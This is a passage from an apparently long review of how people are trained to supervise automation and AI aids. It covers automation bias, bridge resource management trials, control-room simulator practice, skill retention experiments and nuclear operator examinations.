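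Each participant completed six tasks. In two of them, the agent's program contained a defect but passed the automatic checks. The instructions warned all participants that these checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee a correct program. Participants found and repaired the defect in 28 of 71 cases.

The success rate ranged from 8 per cent on one task to 75 per cent on another, while confidence stayed about the same. In 34 of the 43 cases where the defect remained, participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.12 when they failed and 4.30 when they succeeded. An employer who asks supervisors at the end of a course how confident they feel will learn very little about whether they can catch a fault.

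In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond what the task required. But in 23 cases the check was generic, such as running the supplied example again, and in five others participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it. A reminder to check would not have helped those who were already checking in the wrong place.

Participants who rated their programming skills more highly repaired more of the silent defects. Beginners repaired 17 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent, though these groups had only six and seven people. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. This gives some reason to doubt that general teaching about AI can make up for weak knowledge of the work itself, but using AI is not the same as taking a course on it. A proper test would teach AI literacy to a random half of a group and then count the wrong outputs each half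 accepted.

Dissanayake and colleagues also found that alertness may fade quickly. Participants repaired 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second situation, so the researchers treat the result as suggestive. In AutoCAMS, by contrast, students kept checking for two hours after a single failure. But if alertness can fade after one correct task, a yearly reminder will be of little use.

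### Why knowing about a bias may not change behaviour

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, describe how Tesla's president, Jon McNeill, became distracted while using the company's Autopilot, even though he was very well informed. He tried the system in the weeks before the first fatal US accident involving Autopilot in 2016. He wrote in an email that he had driven past exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls, and added, "I know, I know, not a recommended use."

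An operator who has learned about automation bias knows that they will sometimes accept wrong advice, but not which advice will be wrong. The day when a check would reveal fouled pipes seems like any other, so the operator has to check every day to benefit from the lesson.

Checking an AI's recommendations takes time. Suppose an aid makes 40 recommendations a shift, each takes three minutes to verify, and one in 500 is wrong. Checking them all would take two hours of every shift, and the operator would spend about 25 hours for each error found. With other work waiting, skipping a check is understandable. A course cannot change this workload, but the employer can make checks quicker, allow time for them, or require them only where an error would be dangerous.

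Many courses also try to make people trust automation less, but people who trust it less are not reliably better at detecting failures. *Transport safety and human factors in the era of automation* (Papadimitriou, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reviews studies from several kinds of transport. In flight-simulator research, pilots who trusted the automation more monitored it less. But in a ship simulator, deck officer cadets with less trust were no quicker to recognise that the autopilot had failed, and the fastest cadet was the one who trusted it most.

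### The case for awareness courses

The best argument for these courses is that some errors come from ignorance. An operator who believes the alarm covers every cooling problem has no reason to look at the valve. Kahn and colleagues regard users' misunderstanding of what a system can do as a significant contributor to harm, and recommend qualification standards for user understanding. They note that Tesla offered no training in December 2023 with a software update for two million cars that was meant to keep drivers engaged. Owners received a written summary that they did not have to read.

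Kahn and colleagues also accept that knowledgeable users still rely too much on badly designed systems. They cite research in which a little familiarity with a technology made people overconfident. A short course could make supervisors overconfident too, particularly if it ends with a certificate.

Awareness courses can also reach people who will never train in a simulator, such as contractors and the managers who decide how many screens one person watches. A manager who understands why checking takes time may improve fault detection more than another warning to the operators would.

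Trainees may also need instruction before practice can work. The AutoCAMS experiments did not test this, because no group practised without a warning. Trainees who know what the alarm measures will probably understand more easily why it did not detect a seeded fault. This is a reason to give the explanation just before the exercise, where it adds little to the training, rather than in a separate course months earlier.

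A company can test fairly cheaply whether its own course works. It could randomly assign half of its operators to take the course this month and the other half next month, and insert the same unannounced faults into everyone's routine simulator session in between. If both halves miss about the same number of faults, the company should look for something better before it enrols the next group.

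## Team training for bridge crews

Warnings and awareness courses are meant to make one person check more carefully. Several people often work together on a ship's bridge, so training can also cover what they tell each other. Bridge resource management (BRM) trains bridge teams in communication, shared awareness and decision-making.

An officer of the watch may trust an electronic chart that shows the ship on its planned track even though the satellite position has drifted. A lookout who sees a buoy on the wrong side can still prevent a grounding, but only if the lookout reports it and the officer listens. Bridge resource management (BRM) aims to make both more likely.

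Two people do not necessarily check an automated aid better than one. In the experiment on teaching people about automation bias, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that pairs did no better than people working alone. Both members of a pair had the same aid, and each could assume that the other was checking it. But the participants were students who had taken no course in teamwork, so the result does not show whether BRM would have helped them.

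### From the cockpit to the bridge

Bridge resource management (BRM) comes from crew resource management, team training that airlines developed after accidents in which investigators blamed the crew. Reddy (2021), in *‘Bridge resource management’ means a team approach*, singles out the collision of a KLM and a Pan Am aircraft in 1977, which killed 583 people. United Airlines started the first programme in 1981. Shively, Lachter and colleagues say the aim is to make sure teams use all their resources, including every member's opinions.

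Reddy dates the change in shipping to the *Exxon Valdez* accident of 1989, but merchant shipping had begun some training of its own in the late 1970s. From the 1990s onwards, it borrowed heavily from aviation. O'Connor (2011) explains in *An evaluation of the effectiveness of bridge resource management training* that the first BRM courses dealt with the relationship between the master and the pilot, a mariner who comes aboard to guide the ship through difficult waters. Later courses covered human error more broadly.

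There is no standard course in bridge resource management. Wulder, Starren and colleagues, in *Assessment of the Effectiveness of Bridge Resource Management Training*, describe one in Rotterdam with two days of lectures, two and a half days in a simulator and half a day of case studies. Instructors on such courses use eight "clues" to find the human errors behind an accident. The clues include distraction, breakdown in communication, departure from the passage plan and complacency.

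US accident investigators similarly advise bridge teams to cross-check their sources and tell each other about any risk they identify, according to Safety+Health's *NTSB*, a news report on a 2021 accident involving a platform missing from the charts. They also warn that a team relying on a single source can become overconfident.

Since 2012, the STCW convention has required officers to be competent in bridge resource management (BRM). Officers can show this competence through a BRM course or approved experience at sea, although several studies call the course mandatory. The convention does not list the contents of a BRM course in one place, and *Can you teach an old seadog new tricks?* (Tvedt, Espevik and colleagues, 2018) describes the result as typically a generic course of three or four days.

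In *TSB Recommendation M95-09*, issued in 1995, the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, which investigates accidents, recommended that all ship officers demonstrate bridge resource management (BRM) skills as part of their initial training. In March 2026 the board still rated the government's response as unsatisfactory.

### Early evaluations

O'Connor reports that over four years of BRM training at the shipping company Maersk, casualties fell from one per 30 ship-years to one per 90, and insurance premiums fell by 15 per cent. But the company may have improved its ships and procedures in the same years, and nobody compared its record with that of similar ships whose officers had no such training. In Norway, the attitudes of 432 navigators of high-speed craft improved after a two-day course, and some of the change remained six months later, but that study had no control group either.

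Wulder and colleagues compared 10 officers who had taken the Rotterdam course with 14 who had not. In a simulator, each officer brought a small tanker towards a harbour at dawn, then had to replan the voyage because the harbour was blocked. Training centre staff played the rest of the bridge team. The assessors did not know who had taken the course.

The trained officers received a higher average mark for the whole exercise (7.2 against 5.7). They also made about a quarter fewer errors of the kinds on the list of clues, but a simple comparison based on the published averages gives a p-value of about 0.2, so this difference could easily be due to chance. Wulder and colleagues claim only "tendencies". The officers were not randomly assigned to the course, and the centre that sold the course also designed the test around the course's own concepts. For example, eight of the 10 trained officers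 knew the term "message markers", compared with one of the 14 others, which shows that they remembered some of the vocabulary.

### Courses that improved knowledge but not behaviour

The US Navy adapted its course from civilian BRM training in 2006. O'Connor surveyed 166 junior officers, of whom 142 (86 per cent) had taken it. They answered ten multiple-choice questions on subjects such as stress, fatigue and situation awareness (perceiving what is going on, understanding it and predicting what will happen next). They also rated their agreement with statements about teamwork, including one that they would speak up about a problem "regardless of who might be affected".

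O'Connor's timetable for the US course lists 14 hours in the classroom and 20 in a simulator. Four of the classroom hours covered how small errors add up to an accident, and one covered communication. Officers spent 12 of the simulator hours taking a ship through a channel and the other eight planning and carrying out a voyage. *Effectiveness of a simulator-based bridge resource management training module*, a conference abstract on later German research, wrongly describes the US course as classroom-based.

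Trained officers answered 55 per cent of the questions correctly and untrained officers 50 per cent. The two groups' attitudes differed by 0.03 to 0.29 standard deviations. None of these differences was statistically significant, and O'Connor concluded that the course was not having the effect that such training usually has.

That conclusion is more convincing for attitudes than for knowledge. The difference in knowledge was 0.44 standard deviations, with a p-value of about 0.05 when only these two groups are compared. O'Connor used a stricter test because the analysis included a third group, naval aviators. With only 24 untrained officers, the study had a good chance of detecting only differences larger than about 0.6 standard deviations. O'Connor quotes an average gain of 0.59 for crew resource management courses elsewhere, so the survey could easily have missed a benefit of typical size.

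O'Connor also did not record how long ago the officers had taken the course, and the course did not explicitly cover most of the topics in the test. The low scores may therefore be due as much to gaps in the course as to forgetting.

A trial at the German Naval Academy tracked the effects of a classroom BRM course, including how officers behaved on the water. Of 117 junior officers, 57 took five days of BRM and the others followed the academy's standard schedule. The academy assigned six consecutive classes to one or the other according to available resources, and the two groups started with similar knowledge and attitudes. Officers with experience of training helicopter pilots designed the course. It consisted of lectures, accident videos, discussions and exercises in fictitious scenarios.

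Each participant then commanded a real boat in an exercise about delivering humanitarian aid. An observer on board, who did not know which course the participant had taken, rated leadership, cooperation, decision-making and situation awareness from 1 to 5.

The BRM group found their course more relevant and better organised than the control group found theirs. Three weeks later, the BRM group's average score on a knowledge test had risen from 14.2 to 17.4 out of 50, while the control group's had stayed at about 14. Attitudes did not change significantly in either group. On the boats, the groups' average ratings differed by no more than 0.1 in any category. The BRM group completed slightly less of the task (4.1 against 4.3 out of 5), but the difference was not significant.

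Most participants could complete nearly all of the exercise without BRM, so it was too easy to show any improvement in results. This is less of a problem for the behaviour ratings, which left somewhat more room for improvement. The standard schedule also included some teaching on stress and communication, so the trial compared BRM with a little related instruction rather than none.

Tvedt and colleagues studied more experienced people, 94 officers of a Norwegian shipowner, who took a course with two days of lectures and two in a simulator. Most worked in teams of three. Each team did one test exercise before the training and another after it. In one exercise, a crew member was injured on deck and needed evacuation. In the other, the satellite position was wrong, and the team had to discover this while navigating in coastal waters. Three experts rated the teams from video without knowing whether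 it was recorded before or after the training.

The study by Tvedt and colleagues had no untrained control group, although they call it an experiment. All 94 officers took the course. Half did the injury exercise before the position exercise, and the other half did them in the opposite order. Assigning the order at random prevents a difference in difficulty between the exercises from looking like an effect of training, but it cannot separate the effect of the course from the effect of doing a second test.

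Knowledge, tested with the same ten questions that O'Connor had used, improved by a medium amount. Some of the gain could come from seeing the questions twice, although the German control group, which took a different test twice, did no better the second time. Attitudes to stress and to other team members improved slightly. Teamwork, situation awareness and success in the exercise did not improve significantly. The lack of a control group matters less for the lack of significant improvement, since any effect of extra simulator practice should have raised the second score. But with about 25 teams, only a medium or large improvement had a good chance of reaching statistical significance.

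Teams that worked together better also had better situation awareness, and teams with better situation awareness handled the incidents better. Tvedt and colleagues see this as support for the theory behind BRM. However, the same raters scored all three, so a good impression of a team could have raised every score. The lead author worked at the training centre, though he did not rate the teams.

### A short simulator unit with one aim

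The most encouraging controlled result comes from a much shorter course. *Experimental study on the effects of a single simulator-based bridge resource management unit* (Röttger and Krey, 2021) compared 10 German naval bridge teams that received BRM training with 14 that had the usual simulator training, 126 sailors in all. According to the conference abstract, the four-hour unit began with a two-hour lecture that emphasised exchanging relevant information. The teams then practised for an hour in the simulator and received detailed feedback on how they had worked together.

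In a later simulator run, another ship came onto a collision course. Observers counted how often team members reported facts, such as an instrument reading or the sighting of a ship, and how often they said what they thought was happening or intended to do. The trained teams and the control group both reported a fact about every 100 seconds, but the trained teams stated an assessment or intention every 5.5 minutes, compared with every 9 minutes in the control group.

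Only control teams had collisions. The abstract does not give the number, but its test result is consistent with four collisions among the 14 control teams and none among the 10 trained teams. A two-sided exact test on those numbers gives a p-value of about 0.11.

The two publications also differ on how strong the evidence is. In the abstract, the differences in communication and collisions narrowly miss statistical significance, even though the researchers tested communication only for an improvement. Röttger and Krey report both differences as significant. They cite work on a less strict version of the exact test, which would bring the collision result just under the usual threshold if they also tested collisions only for an improvement. The change therefore probably reflects the choice of test, and the result is promising but uncertain.

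The trained sailors rated their training as less interesting and relevant than the control group rated theirs (3.8 against 4.1 out of 5). A navy that chose between the two versions by these ratings would have kept the control group's version, even though that group had the collisions.

### Results by level of evaluation

The table uses the levels of evaluation introduced at the start and lists attitudes separately from knowledge. The last column shows success in the test exercise, because none of these five studies followed officers back to their ordinary work.

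| Study | Satisfaction | Knowledge | Attitudes | Behaviour | Success in the exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wulder and colleagues, 10 trained and 14 untrained officers | Not reported | More knew one course term | Not measured | Fewer errors, possibly by chance | Higher overall mark, small sample |
| O'Connor, 142 trained and 24 untrained officers | Not measured | No significant difference | No significant difference | Not measured | Not measured |
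| German classroom trial, 57 trained and 60 untrained officers | Higher than for the standard course | Improved | No change | No difference | No difference, easy task |
| Tvedt and colleagues, 94 officers before and after | Positive | Improved | Partly improved | No significant change | No significant change |
| Röttger and Krey, 10 trained and 14 untrained teams | Lower than for the usual training | Not reported | Communication attitudes improved | More information shared | Fewer collisions, borderline evidence |

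Knowledge improved in both studies that tested it before and after a course. None of the studies showed a convincing improvement in behaviour, and the best sign of one came from the shortest course. Hosny and others likewise report that bridge resource management (BRM) training is well received, but that the evidence for its long-term effect on behaviour and accidents is inconclusive.

### Why longer courses may have achieved less

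O'Connor blames the content of the US Navy's course. The Navy had taken the course from civilian shipping, which had taken much of it from aviation, and nobody had first studied what naval bridge teams get wrong. This explanation is plausible, but the survey could not test it because it did not include a course based on such a study. O'Connor points out that naval aviators, whose programme was based on research into their own needs, knew much more (69 per cent of their answers were correct). But aviators are also trained and evaluated every year, so repetition could explain their advantage just as well. They may also have known more to begin with.

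Tvedt and colleagues carefully adapted their course to shipping, which may be why knowledge rose. But the shipowner wanted one standard course for officers from two very different trades, and the officers did not train with their own crews. Someone who learns to speak up among strangers at a training centre may go quiet again with a captain who dislikes interruptions.

The German classroom course taught general principles and left participants to apply them to their own duties. People rarely do this without help. Research on hospital teams shows a similar pattern. A classroom course for maternity staff improved one of 11 measures of how care was delivered, while newborn resuscitation training with role play and simulated cases improved five of six measures of teamwork.

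These results don't settle whether classroom or simulator training works better. The conference abstract calls it remarkable that four hours in a simulator did more for behaviour and performance than five days in a classroom, but these were separate trials with different participants and tests, and one of them had an exercise that was too easy. Half of the four hours was also a lecture. Tvedt's course included two days in a simulator without a significant improvement in behaviour, and the US course included 20 hours in a simulator without a significant difference in knowledge or attitudes.

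A better explanation is that the four-hour unit had a narrow aim. Sailors heard why they should share certain information, practised doing so on a bridge and received feedback on whether they had. The test then measured that behaviour. This explanation fits all the results, but no study has compared simulator courses of equal length with and without such feedback. The test also took place during the same period of training, so the effect may fade once the teams return to sea.

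### Accidents before and after 2012

Gommosani, Turan and Kurt (2021), in *Analysis of Maritime Accidents due to Poor Situational Awareness*, looked for an effect on real ships by reviewing about 200 British, Australian and Canadian reports of accidents and near misses from 2007 to 2017. They classified the causes before and after the bridge resource management (BRM) requirement came into force. Communication failures fell from 17 to 6 per cent of the causes. Poor work by the bridge team hardly changed, going from 22 to 21 per cent, and a missing or inactive lookout rose from 7 to 14 per cent.

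These are shares of the causes, so when one falls, others must rise even if the number of accidents stays the same. Some officers had taken BRM courses before 2012, and some had still not taken one afterwards. Still, the figures on lookouts suggest a limit that no course can remove, because in those accidents the officer was alone on the bridge or nobody was keeping a lookout. Gommosani and colleagues also note that the requirement covers masters and officers but not the lookout who might need to challenge them.

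### Finding faults in the equipment

These studies measured teamwork and navigation. None of them reports whether trained teams detect more automation faults, although two included something similar.

In the Dutch simulator exercise, a chart of the area that the officers needed was missing, and nothing drew attention to its absence. Two of the 10 trained officers asked for it, and none of the 14 untrained ones did, a difference that could well be chance (p = 0.16). Noticing that a chart is missing also differs from noticing that a display shows something false.

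Tvedt's position exercise is much closer to supervision. The electronic chart showed the ship in the wrong place, and the team had to discover this by actively gathering information. However, the published averages combine this exercise with the injury exercise, so they don't show how many teams found the error.

The random order of the exercises would allow a better comparison, which would directly test whether BRM helps a crew catch a fault in its equipment. About half the teams faced the false position before the course and the rest after it, so the first group could serve as an untrained control for the second. The trained teams would still have had more practice in the simulator, and with about a dozen teams in each group, only a very large difference would be clear.

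The results on communication are also somewhat encouraging. Röttger and Krey's teams did not report more readings, but they more often said what they thought was happening. An officer who says "we are two miles clear of the bank" gives everyone else a claim to check. This helps only if someone has other evidence, such as the measured depth or a bearing on a lighthouse. The crew may agree on a wrong position if they all take it from the same satellite receiver.

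A test of BRM for supervisors would therefore need to record why a team failed, as well as whether it avoided the bank. A team can fail because nobody notices the false position, because someone notices but stays silent, or because someone speaks up and the officer carries on. BRM mainly addresses the last two. The main risk for a remote operator who watches several ships alone is failing to notice the false position, and there is no colleague on the spot to speak up.

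## How control-room operators learn, forget and are tested on simulators

Chemical plants and power stations use simulators for much the same reason as navies and shipping companies. An operator can let a simulated reactor overheat, find out which reading first showed the problem, and try again ten minutes later. Employers also need to know how quickly operators forget what they practised and how to test what they can still do.

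### What a plant simulator reproduces

A plant training simulator combines a mathematical model of the process with a copy of the operators' screens and controls. The model continuously recalculates temperatures, pressures and flows, so opening a valve changes readings elsewhere. An instructor at a separate station can choose the starting conditions, pause the process and insert faults. A full-scope simulator covers the whole plant and may reproduce every switch in the control room, while a simplified one may simulate a single boiler on an office computer.

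The model has to be accurate about timing as well as values. Sauer, Hockey and Wastell (2000) note that process variables respond very slowly to an operator's actions and that many of them depend on one another. An operator who opens a cooling valve may therefore wait several minutes to see whether it helped, while other readings change for reasons unrelated to the valve.

Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety*, describe a mid-sized example. Their simulator represents a plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, with six sections and 80 possible alarms. Ninety-two people, mostly chemical engineering students, trained for an hour and then dealt with three faults of increasing difficulty:

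- A pressure controller on the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to work a nitrogen valve by hand.
- The nitrogen valve itself failed, and the participant had to discover this and switch to a backup.
- A temperature controller failed together with the manual control for the cooling water, so the participant had to keep watch on the reactor until someone repaired them.

### A session from briefing to debriefing

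Kluge (2016), in *Cognitive Readiness*, a conference presentation on preparing control-room staff for rare situations, recommends a briefing before each exercise and a debriefing after it. For the reactor with the fouled cooling pipes, a session could run like this:

1. The instructor briefs the trainee as if handing over a shift. Production has gone up since yesterday and one pump is away for repair. The instructor says nothing about cooling.
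2. After half an hour of normal running, the instructor begins to foul the simulated pipes. No alarm sounds as the cooling valve creeps open.
3. The trainee either notices the valve or doesn't. The simulator records when the trainee opened the relevant display, what the trainee did next and how close the reactor came to its limit.
4. In the debriefing, they go through the recording together. The instructor asks which reading changed first, what else could have caused it and which earlier exercises it resembled.

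Kluge describes the debriefing as a guided analysis from which operators draw general rules and correct their understanding of the process. It matters most after a fault the trainee missed, because the trainee may otherwise not realize that anything went wrong.

Kluge suggests choosing the faults by rating tasks on difficulty, importance and frequency, and then moving from routine operation to rare but familiar tasks and finally to ambiguous emergencies. Plants naturally pay attention to faults that set off many alarms, since these look dramatic and have written procedures. A fault without an alarm needs more deliberate design. Ramos, Ramos and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Set-Up for Evaluating Operator Performance through Operations Control Room Simulation*, propose one for a refinery boiler. The automation first works properly for a while to build the operator's confidence. The water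 level then falls as if from a leak, and the alarm does not sound, but the level display and its graph remain correct. The simulator measures how long the operator takes to react and whether they open the right valve.

This is a proposed experiment with no results, but it would also make a good training exercise. It tests directly for omission errors, and an operator who fails cannot blame missing information.

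### Evidence that simulator practice helps people notice faults

Few controlled studies in the process industries compare simulator training with cheaper methods. *Impact of training methods on Distributed Situation Awareness of industrial operators* (Nazir, Sorensen and colleagues, 2014) reports a small one, in which 24 chemical engineering students played field operators, who work among the pipes and report to the control room by radio. Half trained for 45 minutes in a three-dimensional simulated refinery, and the other half spent the same time on a slide presentation that included stills from the simulation.

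In the test, an excavator hit a pipe, flammable liquid leaked out and the pool caught fire. An expert trainer played the control-room operator and gave everyone the same messages.

| Measure | Simulator group | Slide group | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported the leak | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 | No |
| Reported the fire | 8 of 12 | 5 of 12 | No |
| Found the first valve | 10 of 12 | 6 of 12 | No |
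| Found the second valve | 9 of 12 | 6 of 12 | No |
| Average time to resolve the accident | 248 seconds | 298 seconds | Yes |
| Average maximum flame height | 4.3 metres | 6.0 metres | Yes |

The simulator group did better on every measure, but the differences were clear only in how fast people dealt with the accident and how far the fire grew. The evidence that the group was better at noticing leaks is weaker, because with 12 people in each group, three more reports of a leak could easily be luck.

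The test also took place in the same three-dimensional refinery where the simulator group had trained. The slide group had to learn its layout while the fire was growing, so part of the 50 seconds may reflect practice with the simulator itself. The advantage isn't entirely artificial, because knowing where the valves are is part of a field operator's job. But Nazir and colleagues did not test whether it carries over to a real refinery.

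A third of the simulator group failed to report the leak after the collision, although such a leak is much easier to notice than a valve that slowly opens. Some of the participants in the study by Amazu and colleagues similarly forgot to acknowledge the critical alarm, although they had practised the procedure within the previous hour or two. The study had no untrained group, so it shows only that people can still make such mistakes after an hour of practice.

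The AutoCAMS research, in which trainees practised with an aid that missed faults, is still the best controlled evidence that practice improves fault detection in a simulated process. Plants that use a simulator only to rehearse start-ups and obvious emergencies shouldn't expect the same benefit.

### Whether realism is worth its cost

Full-scope simulators need expensive installations and many specialists, and are harder to modify than simplified ones. Ramos and colleagues note that few organisations can afford them, and therefore recommend simplified simulators to complement them in studies of human error. They are discussing research, though, and do not establish which kind teaches operators more.

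Kluge distinguishes several kinds of realism, or fidelity. *Physical fidelity* means that the equipment, displays and procedures match those of the real control room. *Cognitive fidelity* means that the exercise makes similar demands on the operator's thinking. *Psychological fidelity*, a broader term, means that the exercise prompts the mental processes that performing the real job depends on. *Action fidelity* means that people behave in training as they would at work. Kluge calls for high cognitive fidelity in all simulator training for rare situations, and for high action fidelity as well when the training covers teamwork.

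An expensive simulator can be a perfect physical copy of the control room and still place the wrong demands on the trainee. If the instructor inserts a fault every five minutes, the trainee never has to keep checking through a long quiet period. An office computer can reproduce that quiet period cheaply, although the company still has to pay for the trainee's time.

On the formaldehyde simulator, one participant pressed the emergency shutdown button when trying to close a window, because both buttons were blue. An operator who trained on screens where the controls had different colours or positions from the plant's could bring the wrong habit to work. A simplified simulator should therefore copy the critical controls exactly, even if it leaves out most of the plant.

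Simulator training should include any AI aid that operators have to supervise. In one group that Amazu and colleagues studied, participants had AI-based guidance as well as written procedures on the screen. Several did not notice the AI's suggestion immediately, and many preferred the written procedure. Some tried to follow both, thought they conflicted and stopped using the AI. Operators could resolve this kind of confusion in training, but only if they train with the version of the aid they will use on shift.

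No study described here compared a cheap simulator with an expensive one while keeping the faults and hours of practice the same. Until one does, a company with a limited budget has good reason to spend it on more sessions and better-designed faults before buying a replica of the control room.

### How much people forget in two weeks

Psychologists at Ruhr University Bochum measured forgetting on a simulated waste-water plant. In the basic task, the operator starts the plant by completing 13 steps in the right order within three minutes. The operator sets valves, waits for tanks to fill and turns on heaters. The operator is also supposed to check and report the level of one tank every 50 seconds, without a reminder.

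Frank and Kluge (2018), in *Is there one best way to support skill retention?*, ran three experiments with 80 engineering students each. In the first experiment the steps had a fixed order. In the second, the last steps depended on which of two temperature conditions occurred. In the third, students had to carry out a second sequence alongside the first. They trained for two hours in week 1, first with a manual and then without it. In week 2, three-quarters of them had a refresher of about half an hour:

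- The practice group started the plant four times and could use the manual.
- The test group started it once, alone with the experimenter and without the manual, after reading that a small town's water supply depended on them.
- The rehearsal group did exercises about the procedure without running it, such as putting the steps in order and finding errors in a sequence.

The remaining students had no refresher. In week 3, everyone had to start the plant without help, and the first attempt counted. The table gives the average output of purified gas in litres.

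| Group | Fixed order | Order depends on conditions | Two sequences at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refresher, best run in week 1 | 337 | 396 | 490 |
| No refresher, week 3 | 83 | 19 | 44 |
| Rehearsal, week 3 | 113 | 1 | 157 |
| Test, week 3 | 135 | 160 | 159 |
| Practice, week 3 | 207 | 106 | 294 |

Without a refresher, the students' output fell by 75 to 95 per cent in two weeks. This drop overstates how much they forgot, because Frank and Kluge compared each student's best training run with a single later attempt. The plant also produces no gas until the operator completes the final steps, so someone who remembers ten of the 13 steps may score zero.

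The share of mistakes is a fairer measure. Students without a refresher made 11–27 per cent of the possible mistakes in training, depending on the experiment, and 53–67 per cent two weeks later. The rate rose much less in the practice groups, from 13–24 per cent in training to 26–35 per cent.

Kluge, Silbert and colleagues (2019) also used the fixed sequence in *Retention of a standard operating procedure under the influence of social stress*. They gave about half of 76 students four practice runs in week 2 as a refresher. By week 3, average output had fallen by about 60 per cent without the refresher and about 25 per cent with it.

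The unprompted tank checks are the part of the task most like supervision. Students without a refresher made an average of 2.9 of the three checks at the end of training, but 1.8 two weeks later. For those with a refresher, the average fell from 2.8 to 2.7. Frank and Kluge found a less consistent benefit. In their experiment with two sequences at once, the refreshed students as a whole did not check significantly more often than the others, perhaps because the main task left them no spare attention.

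Stress also reduced the checks. Just before the final test, half of Kluge's students had to give a mock job interview and count backwards in steps of 17 in front of two unfriendly people in white coats. They then produced as much gas as the others but made about half a check fewer on average. The refresher did not prevent this. Kluge and colleagues suggest that people under stress concentrate on the main task and neglect the secondary one. In an emergency, a control-room operator with a manager watching might likewise follow the procedure well but stop looking at everything else.

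### What a written test can miss

Kluge and colleagues also gave a knowledge test in week 3. Students who had a refresher averaged 26.5 out of 54, and those who did not averaged 25.5. The difference was not significant, although the refresher group had just produced nearly twice as much gas at the first attempt. An employer who relied on the written test would have seen little reason to pay for the refresher.

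This comparison is weakened because the students took the knowledge test after as many as five attempts at starting the plant, which may have reminded the students who had no refresher of what they had forgotten. Knowledge scores did correlate with output on the first attempt (0.52), so the test helped to identify the weaker students. A written test can therefore help identify people who need support, even when it is a poor way to tell whether a whole group has lost its skill.

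By the third attempt, the groups no longer differed significantly in output. That is reassuring for procedures that a plant can safely attempt three times, but an operator whose reactor is losing its cooling may get only one attempt.

### Why routine skill lasts and fault handling fades

The fast recovery suggests that the students had not lost the skill altogether. Frank and Kluge explain it with a theory by the psychologists Robert and Elizabeth Bjork, which holds that knowledge stays in long-term memory but becomes harder to retrieve when people don't use it. Each use makes the knowledge easier to retrieve, while newer and more frequently used knowledge competes with it.

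Operators who adjust production every day can easily remember how to do it. They don't get the same practice in responding to a failed cooling loop, and their daily habits can interfere with that response. When the reactor warms up slightly, they may first think of the adjustment that worked yesterday. Routine work also gives quick feedback, so operators can correct small mistakes before they become habits.

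Kluge's presentation describes a test of whether routine operation maintains fault-handling skill. One group learned to start the simulated plant, then did not use it for three weeks. Another group came back during that time for 20-minute sessions of routine operation, which never required a start-up. Kluge concluded that normal operation alone does not preserve readiness for rare tasks. This supports Bainbridge's argument about unused skills and is another reason to distrust renewal rules based on hours worked.

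Professional operators are likely to lose less skill than these students did, at least in following the steps. The students had two hours of training, whereas operators in a plant have years of experience and usually a written procedure in front of them. But a procedure helps only after someone has recognised that it applies, and the students were told exactly when to begin the start-up task. The experiments therefore test how well people intervene much more than how well they notice a fault.

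### Which refresher to choose and how often

In these experiments, practice was the safest choice. Frank and Kluge had thought a test might work as well or better, since trying to retrieve something from memory often strengthens it more than studying it again. They found no such advantage. However, the practice group started the plant four times in its refresher and the test group only once, so this comparison doesn't show whether four test runs, each followed by feedback, would work better than four runs with the manual open.

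In two experiments, the exercises about the procedure led to about as much output as a test run. But in the experiment where the last steps depended on the state of the plant, students who had done the exercises produced almost nothing. Fault handling nearly always depends on the state of the plant, so a worksheet looks like a poor substitute for operating the simulator.

*What should I do now?*, an evaluation of two short refreshers in the chemical industry, notes that the industry has no refresher standard comparable to those for airlines and shipping companies. In one of its field studies, 24 trainee chemical technicians refreshed their emergency skills in virtual reality. They made fewer errors and responded faster. In the other, 45 people did a game-like team exercise at work over three sessions and used more of the teamwork skills afterwards. The results suggest that short refreshers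 are practical outside the laboratory, which matters because operators are hard to release from shifts.

The Bochum experiments do not show how often operators need refresher training. Each measured performance only after a two-week delay, so whether forgetting levels off after a month or continues for a year is unknown from these results. The refreshed students had also practised just one week before the final test, whereas operators with annual refreshers would spend most of the year much further from their last one.

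People also forget at different rates. In Kluge's experiment, students who did well on a general memory test produced more on their first attempt (a correlation of 0.37). A research summary from Ruhr University Bochum lists task complexity and the learner's ability, motivation and experience among the factors that matter. A fixed interval will therefore be too long for some operators and unnecessarily short for others.

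A plant with a simulator could work out how often its own operators need refresher training. It could randomly assign operators to return after one, three, six or twelve months, give them a fault without warning, and see when performance starts to drop. It should score their first attempt, before any reminder or warm-up.

### Nuclear simulator examinations

US nuclear plants have the fullest existing system for testing supervisors. Licensing law requires an operating test every year. Crews typically leave the shift rota for training every five or six weeks and spend much of that time on a simulator that reproduces their own control room, so they take the annual test with far more recent practice than most operators in other industries.

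In a typical simulator examination, a crew takes over a plant that is running normally or changing power. An instrument fails, then perhaps a pump, and eventually the crew faces a major event such as a broken steam pipe. The examiners have listed in advance which actions they expect and which are critical to safety. They watch how the crew reads the instruments, chooses procedures, operates the controls and communicates. Operators who fail must have further training and pass a new test before they return to licensed duty.

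Passing a simulator examination is good evidence that a crew can handle a serious event on its own plant's controls, at least when its members are alert and the event resembles those in the examination. Failures are also useful, because if three of six crews misread the same display, the plant can change the display or the training before a real event.

The examination is less useful for judging who would notice a subtle fault, because once one crew member points out a drifting instrument, the others can't show whether they would have seen it. A crew can pass every year because one member is observant. Examiners can assess each person's actions and judgement, but they would need separate exercises to measure how well each person detects faults unaided.

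It's also hard to tell whether the examination predicts performance at work. All licensed operators take it, so there is no unexamined group for comparison, and serious events are too rare to compare crews with high and low marks. Ramos and colleagues mention two large programmes, SACADA and HuREX, that collect data on human performance from nuclear simulators. These data can help researchers identify which tasks cause errors. To validate the examination, researchers would also need to know how the same crews dealt with disturbances in the real plant, including small ones that never became accidents.

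Results from one plant may not carry over to a more automated one. *Enabling Situation Awareness Under High Levels of Automation* (Le Blanc, Spielman and colleagues, 2015) compared four levels of automation in a simplified process, as part of research for new reactor designs. With more automation, people kept the process in range better during normal running, but they were less aware of the situation and handled faults less well. Letting operators choose which tasks to automate did not solve the problem. A plant that adds an AI controller should therefore retest its operators on the new system, even if they have recently passed a test.

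### How much a perfect score proves

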